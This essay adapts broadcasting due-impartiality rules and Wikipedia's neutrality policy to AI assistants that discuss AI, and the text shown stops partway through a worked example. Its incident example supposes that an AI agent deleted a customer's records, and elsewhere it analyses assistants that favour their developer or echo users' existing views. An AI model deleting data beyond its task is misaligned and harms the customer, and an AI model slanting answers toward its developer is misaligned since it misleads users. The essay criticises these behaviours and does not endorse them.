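# Adapting broadcasters' impartiality codes and Wikipedia's neutral point of view to AI assistants that discuss AI

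## What the broadcasting codes and Wikipedia's policy require, and of whom

British law requires broadcast news and programmes about contested public questions to meet a standard called due impartiality. Wikipedia requires its volunteer editors to write from a neutral point of view. Both rules tell people who address a very large audience how to treat subjects on which that audience disagrees. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now answer questions on the same subjects, so anyone writing a rule for an assistant, or judging one, has two established standards to draw on. These standards are hardest to apply when the subject is AI, because the company that built the assistant may gain or lose from the answer.

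The broadcasting standard comes from Ofcom, the Office of Communications, which regulates television, radio, telephone networks and online safety in the United Kingdom. It oversees broadcasters including commercial channels and the BBC, the national broadcaster, which households fund through a licence fee.

### How the law reaches a broadcaster

Parliament left the detailed rules to the regulator, Ofcom. Section 319 of the Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to set standards for the content of television and radio programmes and to put them in one or more codes. The standards are meant to ensure, among other things, that broadcasters present news with due impartiality and report it with due accuracy. Many of the other objectives concern separate matters, such as protecting children and keeping misleading advertisements off the air. When drafting the standards, Ofcom must also consider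 what the audience is likely to expect of a programme and how desirable it is to keep editorial control independent.

*Communications Act 2003, Section 320* (2003) extends the duty beyond news to political and industrial controversies and anything that bears on current public policy, in any kind of programme. Television channels and national radio stations must treat these matters with due impartiality, while local radio stations need only avoid giving undue prominence to the views of particular people or bodies. Nearly every service must also exclude its provider's own opinions on these matters, a ban that Ofcom's code repeats as Rule 5.4. According to the official explanatory note, *Section 320* (2003), the purpose is to ensure that programme services are "free from undue bias".

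Ofcom met these duties with its Broadcasting Code, which contains the rules on impartiality in Section Five. The Code binds commercial broadcasters through their licences. Under section 325 of the Act, *Observance of standards code* (2003), each licence has conditions requiring the holder to observe the standards and to run a procedure for complaints about them.

The BBC comes under the Code through a different instrument, the *BBC Framework Agreement* (2016), a deed between the corporation and the government. Paragraph 3 of Schedule 3 requires the BBC to observe the standards that Ofcom sets under section 319. Paragraph 2 also requires it to publish, review and observe its own editorial guidelines, which must incorporate the Ofcom obligations. The guidelines go further than the Code in places, so a BBC editor can comply with the Code and still breach the guidelines.

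The current guidelines, from 2025, put the section on impartiality before the one on accuracy, according to the trade magazine Broadcast, which took this as a sign of the corporation's priorities. The 2019 edition dealt largely with politics and public policy, while the new one covers "controversial issues", including any subject of high public sensitivity or of real debate within one area or community. The guidelines describe impartiality as a matter of "good judgement" rather than a "mathematical formula", and they leave room for objective judgements. The new order does not permit trading accuracy for balance, since the Act lists accuracy and impartiality as separate objectives and the Code requires both for news in a single rule.

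Until recently Ofcom could not enforce any of these rules against the BBC's written journalism. It could only give a non-binding opinion on whether an online article met the BBC's guidelines. The *Updates to BBC Framework Agreement* (2025) changed that by giving Ofcom the duty to set standards for the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) published a draft of the new BBC Online Material Code in July, and its *Statement* (2026) on the code followed on 19 November. The draft mirrored every rule in Section Five but changed the wording where a broadcasting concept did not fit text, for example by replacing "programme" with "online item". Adapting these rules for an AI assistant is much the same task, and Ofcom's draft is the nearest official example.

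| Who speaks | What binds them to an impartiality or neutrality standard |
|---|---|
| Commercial television and radio | Conditions in the Ofcom licence |
| BBC television and radio | Schedule 3 of the *BBC Framework Agreement*, plus the BBC's own guidelines |
| BBC websites, apps and social media accounts | The December 2025 amendments and the Online Material Code, plus the BBC's own guidelines |
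| BBC World Service | No part of the Broadcasting Code applies |
| Wikipedia editors | Wikipedia's own policy, which editors apply to one another |
| AI assistants | No part of the Broadcasting Code applies; the developer decides whether to adopt a rule |

The Code places its duties on the "provider" of a service. Ofcom's *The legislative background* (2021) explains that the provider is the person with "general control" over what the service contains. General control is wider than editorial control, since it includes links and facilities that a broadcaster offers its audience even when somebody else decides what they lead to. The closest equivalent for an assistant is the developer. No employee of the developer approves each answer before a user reads it, but the company chooses the training data, writes the rules of behaviour and decides which tools and websites the assistant can reach.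 The developer therefore has general control in the ordinary sense of the words, though no British court or regulator has had to apply the definition to such a company under this Code.

### What "due" adds to impartiality

Ofcom defines impartiality as "not favouring one side over another". The word "due" qualifies this, and means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. So a broadcaster need not give every view equal time, or cover every argument and all its facets. What is due can vary with the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience probably expects, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled the content in advance. A late-night phone-in and an evening bulletin can treat the same tax proposal quite differently and both comply.

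In its online draft, Ofcom kept this definition and extended it to text. The draft does not require an equal division of time or "focus", and Ofcom's commentary adds that due impartiality does not require symmetry in word count, screen space or prominence. It also treats how people come across an item as part of the context. This version is more useful than the original for writing an assistant's rule, since an assistant has no airtime to divide. Two paragraphs can be duly impartial despite unequal length, and equal length is not enough if one sets out its case and the other only mentions that critics exist.

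Because due impartiality is flexible, nobody can check it by counting, and somebody has to judge what the subject deserves. In broadcasting, an editor makes that judgement first, knowing that Ofcom may make it again. If an AI developer adopts the same wording without an outside body to review its judgements, it alone decides how much impartiality is "due", even on questions that affect its own interests, such as the regulation of AI developers. The word "due" makes the standard workable, but it is also the part of the standard that self-interest could most easily distort, quite possibly without anyone at the company noticing.

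### Neutral point of view and its two companions

Wikipedia's policy requires editors to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic, fairly and in proportion, and to keep editorial bias out as far as they can. Editors may describe a dispute in an article but may not take a side. The Wikipedia community treats the policy as non-negotiable, so the editors of an article cannot set it aside, even if they all agree to.

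The policy works together with two others. Verifiability means that readers must be able to check what an article says against a reliable published source. No original research means that editors may not add facts, analysis or conclusions that no such source has published. Even an editor who can prove a theory that almost nobody holds must therefore publish the proof elsewhere and wait for reliable sources to discuss it. Neutrality on Wikipedia is relative to what these sources have published, which also determines how much prominence each view should get, a principle Wikipedians call due weight.

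Broadcasters have no such limit. They send out reporters, question ministers and air findings that nobody has published before. An assistant falls between the two. It draws on published text, as an encyclopedia does, but it composes a new answer to each question and often gives no source. Users also ask it to compare arguments or reach a conclusion, which would be original research for a Wikipedia editor. If a developer copied the neutrality policy without its companion policies, the assistant would have to represent views in proportion, with no agreed record to take the proportions from.

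### Why assistants invite the comparison

The practical reason is that people have begun to get news from AI assistants. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (September 2026) found that 21% of UK adults use AI tools for news, compared with 60% who use social media and video-sharing platforms and 17% who use news aggregators such as Google News or Apple News. Use is highest among younger adults and in the top socioeconomic groups. The Chinese news site 中国侨网 reported in *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻* (2026) that, in the same survey, 13% of adults had used ChatGPT for news in the past month and 56% trusted news written by AI less than news written by people.

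The 21% may well include people who once asked a chatbot about an election result, because since 2025 the survey has asked about "news" in a broad sense to catch passing exposure. Very few people depend on assistants alone, since only 5% get their news solely through online intermediaries of any kind. News from AI services also rated poorly for trustworthiness, accuracy and impartiality, with only social media and video-sharing platforms lower. Those ratings record public opinion of the services, so they can't establish whether the answers are in fact partial.

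Ofcom groups AI tools with search engines and social media as intermediaries, which it defines as services that help distribute publishers' news but do not produce their own. This definition fits search engines, which list articles for readers to open, better than assistants, which write the answer and choose what to put first and what to leave out. The Broadcasting Code regulates such choices in news bulletins, and Wikipedia's policy regulates them in articles.

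British regulation has been spreading beyond broadcasting. Besides the code for BBC online material, Ofcom has consulted on one for the largest streaming services, and the draft covers impartiality and due accuracy, according to SCL's *Ofcom consults on new content and accessibility standards for streaming services*. Neither the BBC online code nor the draft covers AI assistants.

### What a developer stands to gain or lose

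A newsreader covering a dispute over fishing quotas seldom has a financial interest in fishing, but when an assistant answers a question about AI, its developer nearly always has a stake in the answer. "Stake" here means a financial, legal or policy interest in how the assistant answers. There are four main stakes.

- Revenue. People ask assistants which AI product is best, whether AI can do a certain job reliably, and whether a firm should buy it in place of hiring. The developer sells one of the products.
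- Copyright suits. Writers, artists and publishers have sued AI companies for training models on their work. When a user asks whether such training is lawful or fair, the developer may be arguing one side of that question in court.
- Regulation. Governments are deciding what developers must test, disclose and pay for. Some developers are also under investigation: Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) shows that an inquiry concerning Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, was under way in October. A British user who asks Grok whether Ofcom has too much power over the internet is asking about a body that is investigating it.
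- Reputation. Questions about accidents, safety records, rival companies and the conduct of executives all bear on how the public sees the developer.

The bias, if there is one, need not favour AI. A developer might profit from talk of the technology's dangers, because a dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one, or because strict rules would burden smaller competitors more. Another might profit from playing those dangers down. One company's interests can also conflict, as when a frank account of a product's faults loses sales but earns trust. Anyone checking an assistant for self-interested answers therefore needs to know what its developer wants, because a general test for optimism about AI would miss many of them.

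### Did the codes assume a speaker with no stake?

The law contradicts the assumption that these codes were written for disinterested speakers, such as a public broadcaster or a volunteer encyclopedist with nothing to sell. That assumption is a common reason for doubting that the codes can be adapted to AI assistants.

Commercial broadcasters have owners who want a return and advertisers who want an audience, and Parliament plainly knew this. The objectives in *OFCOM's standards code* cover political advertising, unsuitable sponsorship, product placement, undue discrimination between advertisers, and techniques that influence viewers' minds without their being aware of it. These provisions would be pointless if broadcasters had no commercial interests. Similarly, the ban on airing the provider's opinions is needed only where providers have opinions and a reason to broadcast them. The law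 exempts from this ban opinions about the provision of programme services, which is the broadcasters' own trade.

The BBC carries little advertising on its British services, but its income depends on a political decision. Its Charter runs out at the end of 2027, and the next one will settle how the corporation is governed, regulated and funded from 2028, according to UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), which also reports a committee's warning that the BBC faces managed decline without change. The BBC has taken a public position on its funding. Advanced Television's *BBC* (2026) quotes the corporation's chair, Samir Shah, calling the present model inadequate and pointing out that 94% of adults use the BBC each month while fewer than 80% of households contribute. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the government had not yet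 decided how to update the licence fee, according to Hibbs's *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (2026). BBC journalists have to report on both the licence fee and, every day, the government.

Wikipedia's policy is also written for editors who have views of their own, and under it they should not promote those views in articles.

So having a stake does not by itself put AI developers outside the tradition. Two other differences are more serious.

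An AI developer's stake affects more subjects than a broadcaster's. Broadcasting policy makes up a small share of what a broadcaster covers, whereas questions about AI now involve jobs, schools, copyright and defence, and the developer has a stake in those questions too. A broadcaster with a stake also works under a code that somebody else wrote, and Ofcom can publish a finding against it or, in serious cases, impose sanctions. A developer that adopts a neutrality rule usually writes the rule, trains the model on it and assesses the results itself.

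### Three checks for a borrowed rule

It helps to check each rule's exact wording, its assumptions about the speaker, and the institution it depends on before applying it to an AI assistant.

Rule 5.3 of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless there is an exceptional editorial justification, in which case the audience must be told the politician's allegiance. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover AI assistants, because they are not politicians. Ofcom also took for granted that a broadcaster has other presenters to call on, whereas a developer that lobbies over AI laws has only its own models to discuss them. Ofcom enforces the rule through the broadcaster's licence or the BBC's agreement, and without Ofcom the developer would rule on its own exceptions. The disclosure requirement is the easiest part to transfer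 to assistants. If a party to the dispute has to present it, the audience should know whose side that party is on.

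## Which questions about AI need a balanced answer, and in which reply

Most questions people ask an assistant about AI need only a correct answer. A developer that adopts a due impartiality rule must decide which of the remaining questions the rule covers, and whether each reply must be balanced by itself or balance across many replies is enough. Broadcasters face the same two choices, and Ofcom's Code addresses both.

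### Ofcom's tests for a contested subject

Ofcom defines a matter of political or industrial controversy as an issue "on which politicians, industry and/or the media are in debate". A matter relating to current public policy is one where a government, or a body with a government's mandate to make policy, is discussing a policy or has already decided it, even if there is no debate about it. Either kind of matter is major when it has national, and often international, importance, or similar significance within a smaller broadcast area.

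Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) limits when the impartiality rules apply. A programme may fall outside them if it mentions a policy only in passing and offers no opinion on its merits. A subject does not come under the rules just because people feel strongly about it, and it may still come under them when the audience broadly agrees. An issue may also fall outside the rules if it is "broadly settled". To judge this, broadcasters can look at independent reports, such as those that Parliament commissions, and ask whether science has established the point and whether any established political party or significant scientific institution appears to challenge it. Ofcom's example of a settled issue is the science behind human-caused global warming.

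Rule 5.1 requires news programmes to treat every topic, political or not, with due impartiality, but a broadcaster does not have to find an opposing view for every story.

When Ofcom consulted on the BBC's online code, it explained that the threshold for major matters is high because the extra requirements restrict a broadcaster's freedom of expression. That reason is weak for a developer writing a rule for its own product. The developer can set a lower threshold, which usually adds a few sentences to a reply.

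### Six questions about AI

The tests work well for some questions about AI and badly for others.

| Question | Result under Ofcom's tests | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| How does a transformer work? | Outside the rules | Good |
| Is New York's RAISE Act a good law? | Current policy; major at least in New York | Good, except for the "area" |
| Does training on copyrighted work need a licence? | Controversy and current policy, probably major | Good once law and policy are separate |
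| Could AI cause human extinction? | Controversy, probably major | Poor |
| Which company's model is best? | Probably outside the rules | Poor |
| Was the developer's last incident serious? | Outside until politicians or the media take it up | Poor |

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current assistants, and textbooks explain how it processes text. An assistant asked how transformers work has to answer accurately and clearly, but there is no dissenting view to include.

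Because New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which places safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, the Act would count as current policy even if nobody objected to it. A user who asks what the Act requires needs an accurate description, while one who asks whether it is a good law needs the arguments for and against it. Whether the Act is a major matter depends on the place. A radio station knows its broadcast area, but the same assistant serves people in Buffalo and in Leeds. The July draft of Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026) changed "broadcast area" to "geographical area", which still leaves open whose area counts. It would be simplest to treat a law on AI developers as a major matter for every user, since people far from New York use the products of the companies it regulates.

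Copyright raises both a legal question and a policy question. Whether training needs a licence today depends on a country's law, and a final court ruling could settle that question there. An assistant should then report the ruling plainly, even if its developer lost the case. Whether training *should* need a licence remains a policy question as long as legislators might change the law. An assistant that treats the two as one question will either present settled law as opinion or present a court's ruling as the end of the political argument.

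Ofcom's tests cover human extinction because politicians, AI companies and journalists argue about it, whatever the state of the evidence. Twenty years ago, few politicians had heard of the idea, and the rules might well not have applied to a programme about it. The topic also combines three questions: whether such a catastrophe is possible, how likely it is, and what governments should do. Only the last is plainly political. The other two call for a fair account of what researchers think and why, which is closer to reporting a disputed scientific forecast than to chairing a debate between parties.

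Whether the rule covers "Which model is best?" depends on how "industrial" is read. AI companies disagree about the answer and so do reviewers, so industry and the media are literally in debate. But a literal reading would also make every car review on television an industrial controversy, which can't be what the rule is for. A narrower reading excludes the question, although few questions affect the developer's revenue so directly. Broadcasters have separate rules on advertising and product placement for this sort of conflict of interest, and a developer that borrowed only the impartiality rules would lack them.

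The incident question shows a problem of timing. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, deleted a customer's records last Tuesday. One company's failure becomes a public controversy only when politicians or journalists take it up. Until then, the developer's own statement may be the only account, so a rule that covers only public controversies applies too late. The news rule fits better because it covers any topic. Ofcom recognises news partly by its format, such as a newsreader or a running order of short stories, and an assistant has neither. However, the Act leaves "news" undefined and covers it "in whatever form", so a developer could reasonably treat any question about recent events as a request for news.

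A second condition would cover the last two questions without broadening the meaning of "controversy". The rule would apply if a subject passes Ofcom's tests, or if the answer involves a judgement in which the developer has a stake. It would not apply to plain facts, such as a subscription price.

### Can a developer's lobbying create a controversy?

Ofcom's definition of controversy includes debate within industry, which is a problem when the speaker belongs to that industry. Researchers have repeatedly shown that language models can reproduce passages from their training data. Suppose a developer facing a copyright suit starts denying this, and its trade association and a few friendly commentators repeat the denial. Industry and the media are now in debate, so under a literal reading of the definition, the assistant would have to treat a finding it used to state plainly as one side of a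 controversy that the developer created.

The test for settled issues gives some protection, because Ofcom's list of factors doesn't include objections from companies. It does include objections from an established political party, though, so a developer with enough influence could unsettle a point by lobbying a party to dispute it. Ofcom's list is only illustrative, so the regulator could disregard such an objection, but a developer applying the list to itself might not want to.

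An assistant can close most of this gap if it disregards statements from its developer, and from groups the developer funds, when deciding whether a controversy exists. If independent people also dispute the point, the assistant can include the developer's view beside theirs. The objection is that developers sometimes hold the best evidence, such as unpublished test results, and may be right when everyone else is wrong. That evidence should count once outsiders can examine it.

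Lobbying can also work the other way, when a developer calls an open question settled so that its assistant need not mention the critics. Under Ofcom's guidance, majority agreement does not necessarily end a controversy, and an issue can remain a matter of current policy even when Parliament has a settled position on it. A law that the AI industry supported is therefore still open to criticism after a legislature passes it.

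Once a matter is called settled, the special impartiality rules no longer apply to it, so they don't stop a programme from denying it. Other rules have to prevent that, such as the one in Ofcom's online draft that factual material must not materially mislead. A developer needs a duty of accuracy that covers every answer, whether or not the impartiality rule applies.

### Balance over a series, and balance in one programme

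Under Rule 5.5, a broadcaster may achieve due impartiality within one programme or over a series taken as a whole. Ofcom requires the programmes in a series to be on the same service, have an editorial link, cover the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and aim at a similar audience. Under Rule 5.6, the broadcaster should normally tell the audience about the link. A channel could show a film arguing for nuclear power on Monday and one arguing against it on Tuesday, provided it tells Monday's viewers about Tuesday's film.

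"Like audience" means that people who saw the first programme can choose to see the second. The broadcaster does not have to prove that the same people watched both. Ofcom says, for example, that balancing a programme at 20:00 with a single programme at 03:00 would very probably be unacceptable.

The rules are stricter for major matters. Rule 5.11 requires due impartiality in each programme or in "clearly linked and timely programmes", and Rule 5.12 adds that these must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight. A broadcaster can still spread the views over two such programmes, but not over a loose collection of items across a season.

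A broadcaster that relies on a second programme for balance needs to have one. GB News, a British news channel, has just lost a case about balance across programmes. In February 2024 it broadcast a programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered questions from a studio audience. The High Court upheld Ofcom's £100,000 fine on 4 December 2026, and the channel is considering an appeal (RadioToday, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*, 2026). GB News said it had been in talks with the office of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, about a similar programme, but it had none confirmed at the time (Stanley, *A fine old mess*, 2026).

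Rule 5.13, the undue prominence rule for local radio, applies to all of a station's programmes on an issue taken together, so a single one-sided programme need not be a breach. National stations have no such rule, though Barnett (2026) writes in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* that there has been flexibility for stations, such as the talk station LBC, that are clearly even-handed across their schedule. Barnett, a critic of Ofcom's leniency, also quotes a 2020 High Court judgment against the Russian channel RT. The court held that letting a television service avoid due impartiality "even for one programme" would severely harm political discourse.

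### A thousand users who each ask once

An AI developer might prefer the local radio standard, because it could then defend its assistant by citing the average balance of its replies. That average could hide individual replies that were one-sided.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an assistant once whether AI companies should need a licence to train on copyrighted work. The assistant tosses a fair coin before each reply, and gives only the case for licences on heads and only the case against on tails. About 95% of the time, between 469 and 531 of the replies will be in favour, so an auditor who counted them would find hardly any bias.

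An auditor could score each reply +1 if it argues only for licences, −1 if it argues only against them, and 0 if it is balanced. The average of the 1,000 scores will typically be within a few hundredths of zero, so the service is balanced overall. If the auditor drops the minus signs before averaging, the result is exactly 1, the worst possible, because every user received a one-sided answer.

Asking again is an unreliable way to hear both sides. A user who asks *k* times hears only one side with probability (1/2)^(*k*−1), which is one half after two attempts and one sixteenth after five. Few people ask the same question five times, and those who did would usually get contradictory answers, with no explanation that the answers were meant to balance each other.

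Assistants can also adapt to what users appear to believe, which is arguably worse than choosing a side by coin toss. If 500 of the users favour licences and 500 oppose them, and each receives the case for the view they already hold, the answers are again perfectly balanced in total, but every user has heard only their own side.

These replies do not count as a series under Ofcom's definition. They come from the same service and deal with the same issue, but they have no editorial link. A reader of one BBC article can find the other, but nobody can open a stranger's private conversation to read the other half. Ofcom's online proposals would not change this. Ofcom dropped the "like audience" condition because people reach online material by many routes and are harder to measure, but it still required an editorial link and a signal of that link. Cross-links between two articles might qualify,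 while an automatic list of "related articles" probably would not.

Short videos are closer to the assistant's situation. Cardiff University's *Beyond Reach*, an early report from a study of BBC news on TikTok, found that political clips usually focus on one party and one perspective. The researchers also plan to examine the worry that the BBC controls what it posts on such platforms but not what people see. An AI developer has less of an excuse, because its own system produces the answer each user reads.

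Balance in private conversations should be judged by what one user receives. On a major matter, each reply should be duly impartial by itself, unless the conversation has already supplied the rest. A conversation can work as a linked series, since the same person reads all of it in order. If a user has just read the case for licences and asks for the case against, the second reply needn't repeat the first. But the assistant should not leave out the other side of an open question in the hope of a follow-up, because the user may not ask for it.

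On a less important matter, the assistant could start with one side if it says it is doing so and offers to give the other. A passing mention of a disputed topic needs no balancing. For example, someone who wants help formatting a spreadsheet of compliance deadlines has not asked for the arguments about AI regulation.

Due impartiality does not require a directly opposing argument in each case, so an AI assistant need not add a "critics argue" paragraph to every answer. Sometimes one sentence on the main disagreement is enough. How much space each view should get depends on due weight.

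Averages are still useful as an additional check. If 1,000 replies each included both sides but always put the developer's preferred view first and in slightly warmer language, a reviewer might pass any one of them, because the pattern is visible only across the whole set. A developer should therefore require balance in each reply and also look for a lean across all of them.

### When the user asks for one side

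People often want a one-sided answer. A student preparing for a debate may ask for 600 words in favour of the RAISE Act, and an assistant that insisted on adding 600 words against it would be a nuisance.

Broadcasting has a partial precedent in the "personal view" programme, which presents a particular perspective. Ofcom's definition covers everything from the highly partial opinions of a campaigning lobbyist to the considered argument of an academic. Rule 5.10 requires the broadcaster to signal such a programme clearly at the outset. Rule 5.9 lets its presenter express opinions on contested matters, as long as the programme or series adequately represents alternative viewpoints. Ofcom adds that the presenter may not include those viewpoints merely to dismiss them, and that labelling a programme as a personal view does not by itself make it duly impartial.

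Viewers accept a personal view more readily when they know they are watching one, and the student, who chose the subject and the side, knows even better that the essay will argue one side. The assistant can therefore write it without a warning at the top. It still should not invent evidence or misstate what the Act requires, just as Rule 5.7 forbids a presenter to misrepresent views and facts.

The student's essay differs from a broadcast personal view in several ways. A personal view belongs to somebody whose record and allegiances the audience can weigh, while the essay is a draft of an argument that its writer may not believe. The student may also post the essay on a forum, where readers will not see the request that produced it or any note the assistant wrote outside it.

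Rule 5.9 does not transfer well to AI assistants, because if every persuasive essay had to represent the other side adequately, nobody could get the essay they asked for. A workable substitute is equal service, where the assistant writes the opposite essay just as willingly and as well for anyone who asks. This matters most where the developer has a stake. An assistant that writes a lively attack on AI regulation but a defence full of caveats is favouring one side, even though each user chose the topic.

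Equal service would not excuse the coin-toss replies, because those users asked an open question and the system picked a side for them. Adding "this is a personal view" at the top would make the replies more honest but would still omit half the argument.

The case is harder when a third party picks the side. Companies and campaign groups build chatbots on a developer's model and give it instructions that users can't see. A trade association could instruct its chatbot to argue against new AI laws whenever the subject comes up. This is much closer to a lobbyist's personal view programme than the student's essay is, and Rule 5.10 applies almost unchanged. The chatbot should make clear at the outset whose case it is making, because the reader did not ask for one side and has no other way of knowing.

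## Giving each view its due weight

When a question calls for a balanced answer, someone has to decide which views to include and how much space to give each. Wikipedia has a detailed procedure for weighing each view by the published sources that support it. Ofcom has a looser standard and leaves the weighing to broadcasters' editors. Both are harder to apply when the topic is AI, because the companies that build assistants write many of the sources.

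### How Wikipedia weighs views

A Wikipedia editor looks for the significant views in reliable sources, which are, roughly, independent publications with a reputation for checking facts. Each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. Editors normally leave out the views of tiny minorities, so the article on Earth does not discuss the modern belief that the Earth is flat.

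Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, proposed a test of a view's standing in 2003, and the policy still paraphrases it:

- An editor should easily find support for a majority view in commonly accepted reference texts.
- If a significant minority holds the view, an editor should easily be able to name prominent adherents.
- The view of an extremely small minority does not belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in a side article, even if it is true and an editor can prove it.

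Two editors who disagree about a view can both run this test and compare their findings. The test is less useful for deciding proportions, since editors can't use it to determine whether a significant minority's view deserves one sentence or a third of the article. When sources of roughly equal prominence contradict one another, under the policy editors should describe both positions, drawing on sources that cover the disagreement without taking part in it.

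An assistant can't put minority views in separate articles as Wikipedia does, but it can treat the user's question like an article's title and use it to decide how much weight each view gets. Someone who asks what shape the Earth is doesn't need to hear about flat-Earth belief. If the user asks what flat-Earthers think, the assistant should explain their view properly and include enough of the mainstream position to show where the two differ. Wikipedia requires the same of its articles on minority views.

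An editor can give a view too much weight by writing more about it, describing it in more detail, placing it first, or setting a flattering picture beside it. Wikipedia's policy applies to facts as well as opinions, so an article should not give a minor episode too much space just because it was recently in the news. Similarly, an assistant asked for a history of serious AI accidents could give an accurate list but still favor its developer by covering rival companies' accidents at greater length.

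Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, explain why such a lean is hard to detect. Most of them work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. Neutrality on Wikipedia has two parts, tone and due weight, and they consider weight as important as tone but often much harder to assess. Software can detect a loaded word in a single sentence. To check weight, a researcher has to extract an article's claims, estimate how prominent each one is in outside sources, and notice what the article omits. Most quantitative research has therefore examined only tone. A developer that tests its assistant for loaded language may likewise learn little about whether its answers include the right views.

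### The objection that every side deserves a hearing

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, prefers an older version of the rule. In his last draft of the policy, in January 2002, he wrote that "we should fairly represent all sides of a dispute". The current policy requires only that significant views from reliable sources be represented in proportion. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Sanger adds that if a supposed consensus amounts to one controversial position and needs enforcing, it is probably neither a consensus nor neutral.

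He is right that "significant" and "reliable" are judgements, and that whoever makes them has a lot of power over the article. But a rule to represent all sides doesn't limit how many views a writer must include. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in AI assistants in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. One method they discuss is "reasonable pluralism", in which the assistant presents every reasonable viewpoint. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. They point out that people will dispute the definition, that answers tend to be long, and that presenting opposed views equally can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one.

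The formal definition describes the output as a set of *m* reasonable viewpoints but doesn't specify how much prominence each should get. Due weight does. If *n* of *N* reliable sources support a view, the answer can give it roughly *n*/*N* of the prominence. Wikipedia's editors use judgement rather than calculating shares, but any such judgement still depends on somebody deciding which sources count towards *N*.

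### What Ofcom asks for

Rule 5.7 requires broadcasters to present views on any matter of controversy or current policy "with due weight over appropriate timeframes". A broadcaster may therefore correct the balance over time on a small controversy, but on a major matter Rule 5.12 requires it to give views due weight within one programme or a few clearly linked ones. An assistant is similarly limited when someone asks it only one question about AI regulation, because it has no later answer in which to correct the balance.

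Ofcom's Code defines "due" but gives no method for measuring a view's weight or telling whether it is significant. A broadcaster's editor decides, and may rely on the newsroom's own reporting, while a Wikipedia editor has to cite published sources. Wikipedia's approach has an advantage for an assistant because outsiders can check its answer against the sources. With editorial judgement, they would have to trust the developer.

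Wikipedia's approach needs care on policy questions, though. Experts on machine learning can say how often a model makes mistakes, but they have no special authority on whether a town should let one mark school exams. Teachers, parents and councillors have significant views on that, and an assistant should look for sources that report them. Public opinion doesn't determine a view's weight on Wikipedia, but an editor can report a reputable poll as a fact about the public. An assistant can do the same, as long as it does not offer the poll as evidence that the model marks accurately.

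### How the BBC dealt with false balance

False balance means giving a poorly supported view the same standing as a well supported one. The BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011) examined the problem at length. The Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, had asked the geneticist Steve Jones to assess the BBC's science coverage, and researchers at Imperial College London analysed a sample of programmes and articles.

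Jones thought most of the coverage was very good. But he found that some programme makers applied the impartiality guidelines too rigidly and paid too much attention to marginal opinion on subjects such as the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and climate change. When *Newsnight*, a current affairs programme, covered an official report that had rejected a prominent climate change denier's claims, the denier spoke first, last and for the longest time.

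Jones also compared expert and public opinion on global warming. In a 2008 survey, 97% of specialists in atmospheric physics agreed that human activity had contributed significantly to warming. In a British poll two years later, one person in seven said the climate was not changing, and fewer than half thought scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. Jones suggested that the gap might reflect a failure by the media to balance views of very different credibility. If so, weighing views by their popularity would make matters worse, because earlier false balance may have produced some of that popularity.

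The BBC Trust agreed with Jones that programmes should not treat an opinion as the equal of evidence. Its press release for the review, *BBC science coverage given "vote of confidence" by independent report* (2011), set out the resulting policy. Where scientists have reached a consensus, a broadcaster that adds an opposing view without considering its due weight can make the issue look more controversial than it is. Programmes may still question scientists and include the opposing view, but they must tell the audience how credible that view is. Wikipedia's policy quotes this passage in its advice on false balance.

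Some senior people at the BBC disagreed. Helen Boaden, then director of BBC News, thought science should meet the same criteria as politics or sport. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on impartiality for the corporation, told Jones that the BBC should not close down an argument while intelligent and articulate opponents remained, though they need not get equal time. Jones himself gave a good example in their favour. News organisations had failed to report the work of Australian scientists who thought that bacteria caused stomach ulcers, an idea that seemed eccentric until it won them a Nobel Prize. Wikipedia's rule on tiny minorities would also have excluded their view until reliable sources took it up.

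Labelling a view's credibility answers most of this objection. An assistant can mention a serious dissenter in one sentence and say that few specialists agree, so readers learn of the idea without spending much time on it. In a live studio debate, the audience can easily overlook such a label because a confident speaker appears on equal terms with the other guests.

Jones also separated facts from policy. He considered the evidence for warming overwhelming, but he accepted that what to do about it was still open, and that even a group casting doubt on human-caused warming should have a voice in that debate. An assistant discussing AI should make the same separation. It should say that language models sometimes invent facts, without adding a balancing paragraph, because this is well established. But it should treat whether lawyers should be allowed to use these models in court as an open question.

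False balance requires a consensus, however, and on many questions about AI there isn't one. Some well-known researchers take the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously, and equally well-known researchers dismiss it. Both views meet the second part of Wales's test because they have prominent adherents, but neither meets the first because no standard reference text supports it. An assistant that treated either view as fringe would present more certainty than the field has.

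The problem at the BBC continued after it adopted the policy. In March 2014, Jones said at a public debate that the corporation was still making the same mistakes, as Ponsford (2014) reported in *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'*.

### An invented example with 40 sources

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant is asked whether training AI on copyrighted work needs a licence in a country whose law is unclear, and it finds 40 reliable sources. The answer is no in 18 of them, yes in 16, and something in between in six, such as a licence for commercial training only. The shares are 45%, 40% and 15%, so the assistant would give the two main views about equal room and the middle one rather less.

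Twelve of the 18 "no" sources come from AI developers or people they pay, and 10 of the 16 "yes" sources have ties to publishers, record labels and other rights holders, who also stand to gain. Because the assistant's developer has a stake in the question, removing the 12 "no" sources may look like good practice, but it would leave in "yes" sources with a similar conflict of interest.

| Sources counted | No | Yes | In between |
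|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 18 (45%) | 16 (40%) | 6 (15%) |
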